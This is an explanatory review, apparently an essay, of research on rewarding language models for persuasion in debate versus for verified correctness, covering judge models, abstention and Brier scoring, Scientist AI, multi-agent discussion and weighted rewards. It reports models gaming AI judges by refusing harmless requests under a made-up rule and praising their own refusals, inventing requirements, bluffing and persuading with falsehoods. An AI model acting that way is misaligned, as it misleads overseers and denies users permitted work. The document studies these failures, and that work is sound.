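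However, the falsehoods themselves do not seem to have helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making as many claims as possible. If lying adds little to a model's chances of winning a debate, an opponent who gets the model penalized for even a few lies could remove most of the reason to lie. The opponent would still have to find the false claims among the 22 and explain them in limited space, and the judge would have to take a proven falsehood seriously. One exposed false step is enough to lose the 2018 debate game, but people discussing politics may be more forgiving.

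### Judges that reason before scoring

The problem may be only that the judges were weak or hurried. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges that reason in writing before giving a score are harder to exploit. They used a large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. They then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges on ordinary requests, such as writing essays, and had the reference judge score the results.

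Models trained with judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned nearly full marks from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the judge a list of marking criteria for each request didn't prevent it either, even though the criteria made the judge agree more with the reference judge.

Models trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with both their own judge and the reference judge, and their improvement sped up after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps, so these judges at first seemed to solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, however, they found that a model based on Llama had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite a made-up rule that forbade them and add a favourable assessment of its own refusal. It did this consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected.

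The same trick worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's outputs to those of a baseline model about 90% of the time, which put the model ahead of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5. Based on the scores alone, training would have seemed to go very well. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against the pattern, without success.

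Liu and colleagues also tried judges that compare two answers and choose the better one, so that each answer competed with others from the same model. This resembles debate more closely, but the model still learned to cheat, for example by inventing extra requirements that its own answer met and the rival answer did not. The rival answer had been written in advance, so it could not include a rebuttal.

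A critic could have objected in one sentence that the request was for an ordinary essay and the supposed rule did not exist. This differs from an obfuscated argument, where the critic can't find the flaw. It is uncertain whether the objection would have changed the judge's verdict, because warnings about the same trick in the judge's own instructions had not worked. A specific objection may work better than a general warning, and the DeepMind experiments suggest that a critic can reduce judge hacking on maths problems. But those experiments also needed a limit on the critic's replies, because the critic learned to exploit the judge too.

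None of these four studies tested real debate, so they can't show that debate training fails. They do show that approval is a poor substitute for correctness when no opponent can rebut an answer, and that a stronger judge or a rival answer is not enough to fix this. The case for debate therefore depends on the rebuttal itself. A simpler argument for rewarding only truth is that, where correct answers are available, one could train on them directly. Debate experiments on questions with known answers already use RLVR as the upper bound, and an audit of self-play judges needs hidden correct labels.

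### Correctness without guessing

Rewarding correctness also has a flaw, because giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under a 1-or-0 reward, even a random date, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than "I don't know".

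Kalai and colleagues focused mainly on tests of finished models, which influence what developers train for. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked each answer or component as right or wrong and gave no credit for answering "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that gives that answer when unsure. Adding a few tests for made-up answers would change little while the main tests still favour guessing.

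They suggest stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues' text gives 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer.

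The same arithmetic works for training rewards. A developer can also score mistakes as 0 and give some credit *c* for abstaining. The model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above *c*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate values of *c* significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

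*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards an admission of uncertainty on short factual questions as much as a correct answer. With this reward alone, the safest strategy would be to abstain on every question, but the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% before training to 40.2% on PopQA, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA.

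These abstentions were fairly well chosen, but the trained model also declined some questions it would have answered correctly. It answered 44.8% of the PopQA questions and got 40.2% of those right, which is only about 18% of the whole set. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold to be explicit.

### Scoring stated confidence

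A threshold gives the model only two choices, while a proper scoring rule uses more information because the model has to state a probability. The usual example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

Take an answer that is right 70% of the time. If the model reports a confidence of 0.7, it loses (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 when it is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 1.0, it loses nothing when it is right and a full point when it is wrong, for an average of 0.30. Understating its confidence also costs more than telling the truth:

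| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If the true probability is *p* and the model states *q*, the average loss is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when the model states the true probability. The second depends on how uncertain the answer is, and the model can't reduce it by changing *q*.

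A model trained only on the Brier score could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the Brier score from the ordinary reward for correctness. If a calibrated answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². An answer that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.49 on average, one that is 40% likely earns 0.16, and a deliberate mistake earns 0. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is.

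Not every proper scoring rule can do this. The logarithmic score, which is also common in forecasting, sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. Adding it to the correctness reward gives a calibrated 50% answer an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% stated confidence earns 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers to hard questions. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule avoids this problem, provided the developer gives correctness enough weight.

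In their experiment with multi-paragraph questions, the added score almost closed the gap between stated confidence and success. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from some of those questions, so that the model would meet real uncertainty. The results on six other sets of questions, which the model had not trained on, are a more demanding test:

| Model | Accuracy on new kinds of question | Average gap between confidence and success |
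|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained on correctness and the Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone made the model slightly more overconfident on unfamiliar questions than it had been at the start. Adding the Brier score halved the original gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.21, which is still large, so calibration carried over only partly to these questions.

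Rewarding true answers can also produce a dishonest model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most likely to be true. A developer without access to the model's beliefs can't reward honesty directly, but can reward true answers and hope that the model learns to report its beliefs. The model might instead learn to report whatever the answer key is likely to contain. Both habits earn the same reward as long as the key is right, but they can lead to different answers on questions where the key would be wrong or where none exists. The paper shows that training on true answers may therefore produce an agent that is dishonest outside the situations it trained on.

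### The Scientist AI proposal

A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more radical way to take persuasion out of training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but does not act in it. The group suggests using it, among other things, to research how to build more capable AI safely, which they consider especially dangerous to leave to AI agents.

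Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, objects both to debate and to training assistants to please people. Its *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that such training teaches an assistant to choose its words for their effects, which leads to flattery and to goals nobody intended. Scientist AI is instead built around a *Predictor*, whose only task is to estimate how likely statements are to be true. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

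The design depends on separating what people say from what is true. Suppose a hundred websites claim that a supplement cures colds. A language model trained to imitate text may learn to repeat the claim. The Predictor's training data would instead record that each website *asserted* it, which is true even if the supplement is useless. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds a separate statement, in factual wording, that the supplement cures colds. The data doesn't label this statement as true or false, so the Predictor has to find the probability that best explains all the data, which might include clinical trials and the fact that many of the websites sell supplements.

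The target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach by starting from some initial assumptions and updating on all the evidence. The 2026 paper argues that a Predictor close to this target would be accurate and honest, and proves under stated assumptions that training moves the Predictor towards it.

The other main requirement is that training must ignore the consequences of predictions. If a system publishes the probability of a bank run and is rewarded when its forecasts come true, a confident warning might earn the reward by causing the run. Such a reward can teach a system to influence people even though it is based on real events and needs no judge. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed objective that its own forecasts can't affect. It could still predict that a warning would cause a panic, but it would not be rewarded for causing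 one.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the proposal, Bengio says that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. (ELK, eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) He also argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident, because such predictors make up a tiny fraction of all possible predictors. This is reassuring only if training doesn't favour them for some other reason.

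The 2026 results are theoretical, and it is hard to know how close a real neural network would come to the ideal probabilities in practice. Researchers could eventually check the Predictor's estimate for the supplement against the results of a good trial. A claim that nobody can test also has a correct posterior in theory, but nobody could calculate it to check the network's answer. Researchers would have to trust that good calibration on testable claims extends to untestable ones. Critics also doubt that the approach can catch up with commercial AI models, which are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

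### Where the checks run out

Every version of this view depends on ground truth, which is scarce for many of the questions where people would most want reliable AI advice, such as whether a research plan is sound, whether a new policy will do more harm than good, or whether a long record of an AI agent's work contains signs of sabotage. Some of these questions can be checked later, just as a forecast can be given a Brier score once the outcome is known. But the answer may come too late for training, and people may still disagree about whether a plan was wise after seeing the result.

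If only truth earns a reward, a developer can't train directly on questions whose answers can't be checked. The developer can hope that honesty learned on other questions carries over, or try to make more questions checkable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* takes the second approach for factual claims by comparing them with retrieved documents, although the documents may be incomplete or wrong.

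*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extends automatic checking to maths problems without reference answers. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. The system then translates the problem and the candidate answer into the formal language of Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and searches for a proof that the answer is right. If it finds one, the attempts that gave this answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Voting reduces the computation needed, because the system has to check only one answer per problem.

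Chen and colleagues trained three small models on 7,500 problems without showing them the answers. Averaged over nine benchmarks in maths, coding and other skills, the largest model scored 43.9%, the same as when it trained on the correct answers. It scored 41.6% when the reward was an AI judge's verdicts. The two smaller models scored within about 0.3 points of their results with correct answers, and higher than with an AI judge.

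A failed proof search is harder to handle, because the candidate may be wrong or the system may just have missed a proof. Rewarding the most popular answer anyway reduced the largest model's average to 34.2%, and the model solved none of the problems from two recent rounds of a US school competition. *JURY-RL* instead slightly penalises the popular answer and shifts some reward to better-supported alternatives.

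Suppose that on the secretary's letters problem, five attempts give 128, two give 704 and one gives 576. The system can't prove 128, so each attempt at 128 gets about −0.002, each 704 gets +0.11 and the 576 gets −0.20. Here the fallback happens to reward the right answer, 704. If two attempts had given 576 and one had given 704, the same formula would have rewarded 576 and penalised 704. In these cases the reward depends on which of the less common answers is more popular, with no check of whether it is true. Giving no reward after a failed search worked almost as well for the largest model, at 43.2%.

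A successful proof does not guarantee that the answer is right. When the system accepted an answer, the answer was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the AI judge. The system accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Lean's proof checking is very reliable, so Chen and colleagues trace the mistakes to earlier steps, especially the translation. If the formal statement does not mean the same as the original question, a valid proof can still support a wrong answer.

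Translating a competition problem into formal language is a technical difficulty that better tools may largely remove. Translating a question about whether code is maintainable or a policy is fair would first require someone to decide exactly what "maintainable" or "fair" means. A proof checker can't make that decision, and people who disagree about the answer will often disagree about the definition too.

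## The view that models should argue without competing

A developer can have several models read one another's answers, point out mistakes and revise, while rewarding each model only for being correct. Researchers call this kind of discussion *multi-agent debate*, although no model is rewarded for winning. On this view, debate helps because the models exchange reasons, and competition only adds a motive to mislead, so the developer can drop it.

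### How a discussion works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure in which copies of one model answer separately and then revise their answers over one or more rounds. In later versions, a vote settles any remaining disagreement.

One of their examples is about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy guessed at the number of rubies and got 225 gems. The other worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this, the first copy corrected its ruby count but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560, then accepted 595 a round later.

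With three copies of a model and two rounds, discussion raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% for a single answer to 81.8%, while a vote among three separate answers reached only 69.0%. On school maths problems, a single answer scored 77.0%, discussion 85.0% and a vote 81.0%, but the gap between discussion and voting is about the size of the statistical error. Sometimes the group reached the right answer even though every copy started out wrong, which a vote can't do. Du and colleagues also found that the models agreed with each other rather easily, and that prompts encouraging stubbornness led to better answers.

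### The case against the contest

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue for removing competition from debate. Debaters whose reward depends only on the verdict can say anything without penalty, which economists call *cheap talk*. One stable outcome is that the judge ignores both debaters and neither has a reason to say anything informative. Competition alone therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement. They also object to discussions that aim for consensus, because models may drop a disagreement that would have exposed an error. They propose rewarding each debater for how much its message reduces uncertainty about the right answer.

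Their proof that cooperation is better compares the worst stable outcome of the contest with the best one under cooperation, so it doesn't show that a typical contest does worse. The ideal reward also depends on the right answer, which makes it a truth-grounded reward. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues didn't train the models with it. They only told them to cooperate, compete or seek agreement while looking for errors in GPT-4's responses. The scores below, averaged over ten runs, penalise missed errors more than false alarms:

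| Pair of models | Better model alone | Told to cooperate | Told to agree | Told to compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |

Competition did badly here, but cooperation was only slightly better than the stronger model alone, and worse than it when the partner was weak. The cooperative set-up also included automatic quotation checks and had debaters list weaknesses in their own claims. Some of its advantage over competition may come from those features, which could be added to a competitive set-up too.

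### Discussion or a vote

If exchanging reasons helps, models that discuss a question should do better than models that vote without talking. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this with five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer was right 72.1% of the time, the best form of discussion reached 73.8%, and a vote reached 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

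Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the discussion format with the best overall score got 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and that format 73.4%. For Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead without arithmetic. Voting did about as well as discussion or better, and it takes less compute because the models don't have to read and answer each other.

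Discussion also gives each model a second chance to think, which may help even if seeing the other models' answers doesn't. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 multiple-choice questions. A vote on the first answers was right 76.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.35% when the copies reconsidered disputed questions alone and voted again. Having them read each other's reasoning instead produced the same accuracy with 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong. On the disputed questions, 37% of individual answers changed when a copy reconsidered alone, so a change of mind during a discussion is weak evidence that the discussion caused it.

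*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three models discussing a question for three rounds with a vote over nine separate answers. It found that discussion had no advantage at this equal budget, and that nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. Discussion may do better in some settings, though. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that reaching a consensus generally beat voting for models with 30 billion or more parameters, while voting was better for models with 8 billion.

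### Why discussion may not help on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. A model's opinion can be pictured as an urn with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. The model answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. In a discussion among five such models, each adds a ball to its urn for every answer it sees, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the urn goes from 6 right balls out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. Some discussions move towards the right answer and others away from it, but the average stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

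Voting helps because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If five models each independently have a 60% chance of being right on a question with two options, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Discussion makes their answers more alike without making each one more accurate. If the five always end up agreeing, their vote is right only 60% of the time.

The theorem assumes that each model hears from others that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. It also assumes that each answer counts as one more ball, however good or bad the reasoning behind it. Supporters of discussion should reject the second assumption, because a model can check the reasoning it hears. In the treasure problem, the first copy could check that 175 − 35 is 140. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory, by Hu and colleagues, in which models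 use the discussion to infer a hidden concept behind the question. Under that theory's assumptions, discussion can beat a vote.

The evidence is fairly close to the martingale prediction that discussion doesn't change the models' expected accuracy. In the *Debate or Vote* experiments, average accuracy barely changed between rounds. Hao and colleagues found that individual accuracy on disputed questions was higher after a full discussion (45.9%) than after reconsidering alone (42.2%), but this gain didn't improve the group's vote.

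Choi and colleagues also used the answer key to stop any model from changing a right answer. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average to 82.9%, six points above voting. Part of the gain comes from giving each model several chances to find the right answer and keeping that answer once it is found. Still, the result suggests that models abandon many right answers during ordinary discussions.

### Giving up a right answer

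*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports this effect in groups of three models of differing ability. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, two copies of Llama and one of the weaker Mistral scored 51.8% by voting on their first answers and 43.6% after discussion. On common-sense questions, every group tested got worse after discussion. Results were better on school maths, where one group improved from 88.4% to 92.8%. Overall, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

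When these discussions make models less accurate, it is hard to tell whether the cause is bad arguments or mere disagreement. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, isolated the effect of disagreement by telling 23 models that four others had all chosen the same wrong answer, without giving any reasons. The models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, 54.8% on hard science questions and 71.0% on obscure facts. Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses. But even when models had kept a correct answer against one wrong peer, they abandoned it against four in 14.7% of cases on MMLU and 34.4% on the science questions.

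How often a model conforms also depends on who its peers are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, assigned models to a meaningless "Group Blue". The models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it was also labelled blue and 4.2% when it was labelled green. A model that conforms may not have been persuaded, since *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that models which had yielded to the majority still represented their original premise internally.

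These experiments use scripted peers who are all wrong, which makes discussion look worse than it usually is. In the real discussions that Hao and colleagues studied, models were more likely to adopt a peer's right answer than to abandon their own right answer for a wrong one. But about half of the models that were wrong and kept their first answer when reconsidering alone had no peer with the right answer.

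Telling models to stand firm does little to solve the problem. The best published prompt that Hussain and Nielbo tested helped models keep 7.9 points more of their correct MMLU answers, but also made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved both figures, but only on subjects where the models could work out the answer themselves. Wynn and colleagues found that promising models a payoff for each correct answer didn't help, but the promise was only a sentence in the prompt and did not change the models' weights.

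### Training models to use each other's answers

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes *Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning*, which adds a second stage to ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on maths problems. The model first attempts a problem eight times, and a program gives each attempt +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The system discards problems where the attempts are all right or all wrong. It then picks two attempts, either at random or by taking one from each of the two most common answers, and shows them to the same model. The model writes up to eight new solutions, which the program scores in the same way. Training uses both sets of scores to update the model's weights.

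Suppose that five attempts at the secretary's letters problem give 128, two give 704 and one gives 576. Pairing the two most common answers means the model sees a solution for 128 and one for 704, in random order. If it sides with the majority, it gets −1. It gets +1 only if it ends with 704, most likely by working out which solution fails. The model gets no reward for making either attempt persuasive.

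Liu and colleagues hope, in effect, to add balls to the urn that come from the model's own checking. Suppose each model adds five balls for the answers it sees, as before, and five more for its own assessment of the arguments. If four of the second five are right on average, the urn goes from 6 correct balls out of 10 to 13 out of 20, or 65%. Accuracy now rises on average, but each further round adds less because the urn is fuller. The models' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. This fits the common finding that discussions improve early and then stall or decline.

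The largest model they trained, Qwen3-8B, gave these average results on four sets of maths problems, with five copies and one round of discussion:

| Training | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Self-debate, random pairs | 56.4% | 60.0% | +3.6 |
| Self-debate, two most common answers | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

The two smaller models also improved, though by less. The training clearly made discussion more useful, but it's less clear that discussion became better than voting. Five copies and one round of discussion produce ten answers, while the vote in the table uses five. A vote over 32 separate answers from the same model (four on one of the sets) averaged 65.0%, which is higher than the score after discussion, although it took more computing.

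Self-debate also raised the accuracy of a single answer from 52.7% to 56.3%, which may matter more in practice because the user doesn't have to pay for a discussion. But the second stage roughly doubles the number of solutions the model trains on for each problem, and this may account for some of the gain.

*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains separate critics, which see several first answers and then write their own. A critic's training score is based on its correctness minus the average correctness of the first answers. Ignoring a small bonus for brevity, a correct critic scores 2 if all the first answers were wrong and 0 if they were all right. The first answers are fixed before the critic replies, so the subtraction doesn't change which reply is best, but it gives more weight in training to cases where the critic corrects the group. The whole system raised a very small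 model's average on five maths tests from 39.9% to 41.9%. DeepScaleR, a version of the same model trained on a much larger dataset, scored 44.3%.

It is hard to tell from a team's final answer which messages helped. *Avalon-M1* (2026) does not try to, and gives every agent in a team the same reward. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead scores individual messages. In its game, each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team must find the best option. If a message raises the probability that each of two teammates gives the best option from 1/4 to 1/2, each gains one bit of information and the message scores two bits. The speaker gets this reward only if the rating it shares is true and it had seen that rating or heard it from a teammate, and it is penalized for making up a rating.

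This comes closer to rewarding honesty than an answer checker does, because the program has a record of what each agent has been told. After this training, three small models improved on all seven collaboration tasks they were tested on, none of which had appeared in training. Outside such a game, there is rarely a complete record of what each speaker knows.

### Flaws that nobody gains by finding

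Under these rewards a model has no reason to bluff, which is an advantage over the DeepMind critic, which could be rewarded for attacking correct solutions. But competition gives a model a reason to look for mistakes. Suppose two models prepare a data analysis together, and one notices that the other has accidentally dropped a tenth of the records. The reviewer will see only the finished analysis and will probably approve it. If both models are rewarded for approval, neither gains by mentioning the mistake, whereas the critic in a constant-sum debate would gain by telling the judge.

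Checking the result against a known answer would give the models a reason to mention the missing records only if those records changed the result. Likewise, a model gets no extra reward for pointing out that a solution to the letters problem reached 704 only because two mistakes cancelled out.

Cooperation therefore depends on ground truth even more than debate does. When nobody has the answer, a contest before a good judge can still give models a reason to expose errors. Self-debate training, however, can't score attempts without a reference answer, and reference answers are scarce outside subjects like maths. A developer could instead reward cooperating models for agreement or a judge's approval, but the models could earn either reward by settling on the same convincing mistake.

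## Ways of combining the two rewards

Supporters of a combined design want to keep the debate but use ground truth so that models don't gain by fooling the judge. How well this works depends on which model receives which reward and on what happens when nobody can check the answer.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) argues that models trained on known answers risk memorising them, while models that learn to persuade develop reasoning skills that carry over to new questions. The DeepMind experiments by Kenton and colleagues support this only partly. Rewards on new questions stayed closer to rewards on training questions when a judge gave the reward than when an answer checker did, but the model trained with the answer checker still got more of the new questions right.

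### A weighted sum

The simplest design adds the two rewards together. Evan Hubinger had proposed an early version by February 2020, in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. His version builds on *amplification*, in which a person answers questions with a model's help and the model learns to imitate the assisted person's answers. In his version, each side of a debate is a person working with the model. Training rewards the model for winning and penalizes it for any difference between its own answer and the assisted person's.

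Hubinger listed three ways to combine the two rewards. A developer could give each a weight, maximise the debate reward while keeping imitation above some minimum standard, or make the imitation penalty part of the debate reward itself. The weights could also change during training. After each argument, the assisted person would decide whether the question already had a good enough answer, so easy questions would involve less debate than hard ones. The imitation penalty favours the assisted person's answers, which may be wrong, so the proposal did not yet reward verified correctness.

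One commenter objected that the case for debate rests on its equilibrium, the point at which neither debater can gain by changing strategy, and that Hubinger's changes might move it. Suppose a model advises a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock a third of the time when the model recommends paper. Instead of recommending each move equally often, the model should recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time, so that the person still plays all three equally often. Hubinger replied that he was not very worried about this because he mostly wanted the debate reward to fade out by the end of training.

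A small calculation shows what the weights have to achieve. Let *a* be the weight on winning and 1 − *a* the weight on being correct. Suppose the proposer knows the right answer and can either argue for it or argue for a wrong one. With made-up figures, a truthful argument wins 60% of the time and a misleading one wins 90% of the time. The expected rewards are then

truthful: 0.6*a* + (1 − *a*)

misleading: 0.9*a*

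The truthful argument earns a higher average reward than the misleading one if 1 − *a* is greater than 0.3*a*, which means *a* must be below 1/1.3, or about 0.77. At *a* = 0.5, the truthful argument earns 0.80 on average and the misleading one 0.45. At *a* = 0.8, they earn 0.68 and 0.72, so the model gets more reward by misleading.

The 0.3 in this calculation is the *win-rate gap*, or how much more often a misleading argument wins than a truthful one. For a gap *g*, the limit on *a* is 1/(1 + *g*). If truthful arguments win more often, the gap is negative and any weight on winning will do, including 1. Irving and colleagues expect truthful arguments to have this advantage in a well-run debate.

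So far, every question has had a known answer. If only a share *q* of questions have one, and the model can't tell which, the average correctness reward falls to *q*(1 − *a*) and the limit on *a* becomes *q*/(*q* + *g*). With known answers to 10% of questions and the same gap of 0.3, *a* must be below 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

| Win-rate gap | All questions labelled | 10% labelled | 1% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
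| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The designer can raise these low limits by increasing the reward for each correct answer that someone checks. If only one question in ten has a label, multiplying the correctness reward by ten brings the limit back to 0.77.

None of this helps if the model can tell which questions have labels. On a question without one, a truthful argument gets a reward of 0.6*a* and a misleading one gets 0.9*a*, which is 50% more whatever the weight is. Cutting *a* from 0.5 to 0.01 makes both rewards small, but training compares attempts with each other, and many algorithms rescale the rewards for each question so that a small difference counts as much as a large one. Setting *a* to zero removes the incentive to mislead, but then the unlabelled questions provide no training.

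A model could often tell the two kinds of task apart, since a competition problem looks very different from a request for a research plan. A developer could disguise some of the differences, but a model that has seen thousands of examples of each would probably still learn to distinguish them.

The calculation also assumes that the proposer knows the answer. If its honest attempts are right only half the time but still win 60% of debates, the limit with full labels falls from 0.77 to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The gap may also change during training. For a proposer that knows the answer, a weight of 0.7 is safe with a gap of 0.3, but if it learns to mislead more skilfully and the gap widens to 0.5, the limit drops to 0.67 and misleading earns more reward than honesty.

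### How training moves the limit

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a similar calculation without debates. They asked models whether short Python functions were correct. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward *b*, because that answer could not be checked. The answer "buggy" earned *r* if the model also gave an input on which the function failed, and nothing otherwise. A model could therefore call a buggy function correct and still earn *b*, much as a debater can win with a misleading argument when the judge is easily fooled.

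If a model finds a working input with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns an average reward of *pr*. The model should therefore stay honest if *pr* is greater than *b*. One of the models succeeded 73.5% of the time before this training, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov ran a similar test on logic puzzles and school maths, where the model got the guaranteed reward for saying "I don't know". Across seven set-ups, no run with *pr* above *b* ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time.

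Just below the limit, the result depended on whether the model could improve fast enough. In one set of logic puzzles, *pr* started at 95% of *b*, and all four runs first drifted towards bluffing. But the reward for valid answers also made the model better at producing them, and its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86. Honesty then earned more reward than bluffing, and the runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest answers. In a control condition, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four runs collapsed into bluffing. The truth-grounded reward helped by making the model better at producing valid answers as well as by raising the reward for honesty.

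Setting the reward for the honest answer too high caused a different problem. Before training, the two code models labelled 80% and 74% of correct programs as correct. After training, the figures were 79% and 78% with *pr* at twice *b*, but 45% and 52% with *pr* at three times *b*. Training the models to label buggy programs as buggy had made them label correct ones that way too. A critic with a very large bonus for confirmed flaws might plausibly start reporting flaws in correct answers, which is a reason for caution about multiplying the correctness reward by ten.

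These results suggest starting with a high reward for checked answers and cutting it later. On a harder set of logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with *pr* at 92% of *b* from the start. Its share of honest answers fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20–47%. When they first trained it for a while with rewards only for answers that passed the check, the share stayed at or above 67% after they switched to the same rewards as before. A combined design would therefore begin with a high weight on correctness and add the contest once the model is good at the task. Hubinger instead wanted the contest to fade out. Nobody appears to have compared the two orders in debate training.

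The collapsed models still encoded whether a puzzle's conclusion followed from the rules. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity before the main training and applied it afterwards to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

### Why an assigned side cancels the truth reward

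The weighted sum works only if the proposer can choose its answer, and many debate experiments remove this choice. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, for example, made each debater argue for the wrong answer half the time. A debater told to defend 128, a wrong answer to the secretary's letters problem, gets 0 from an answer checker however it argues. Because that score never changes, training can't use it to favor one attempt over another. Only the persuasion reward varies, so the debater learns to persuade even if that reward has only 1% of the weight.

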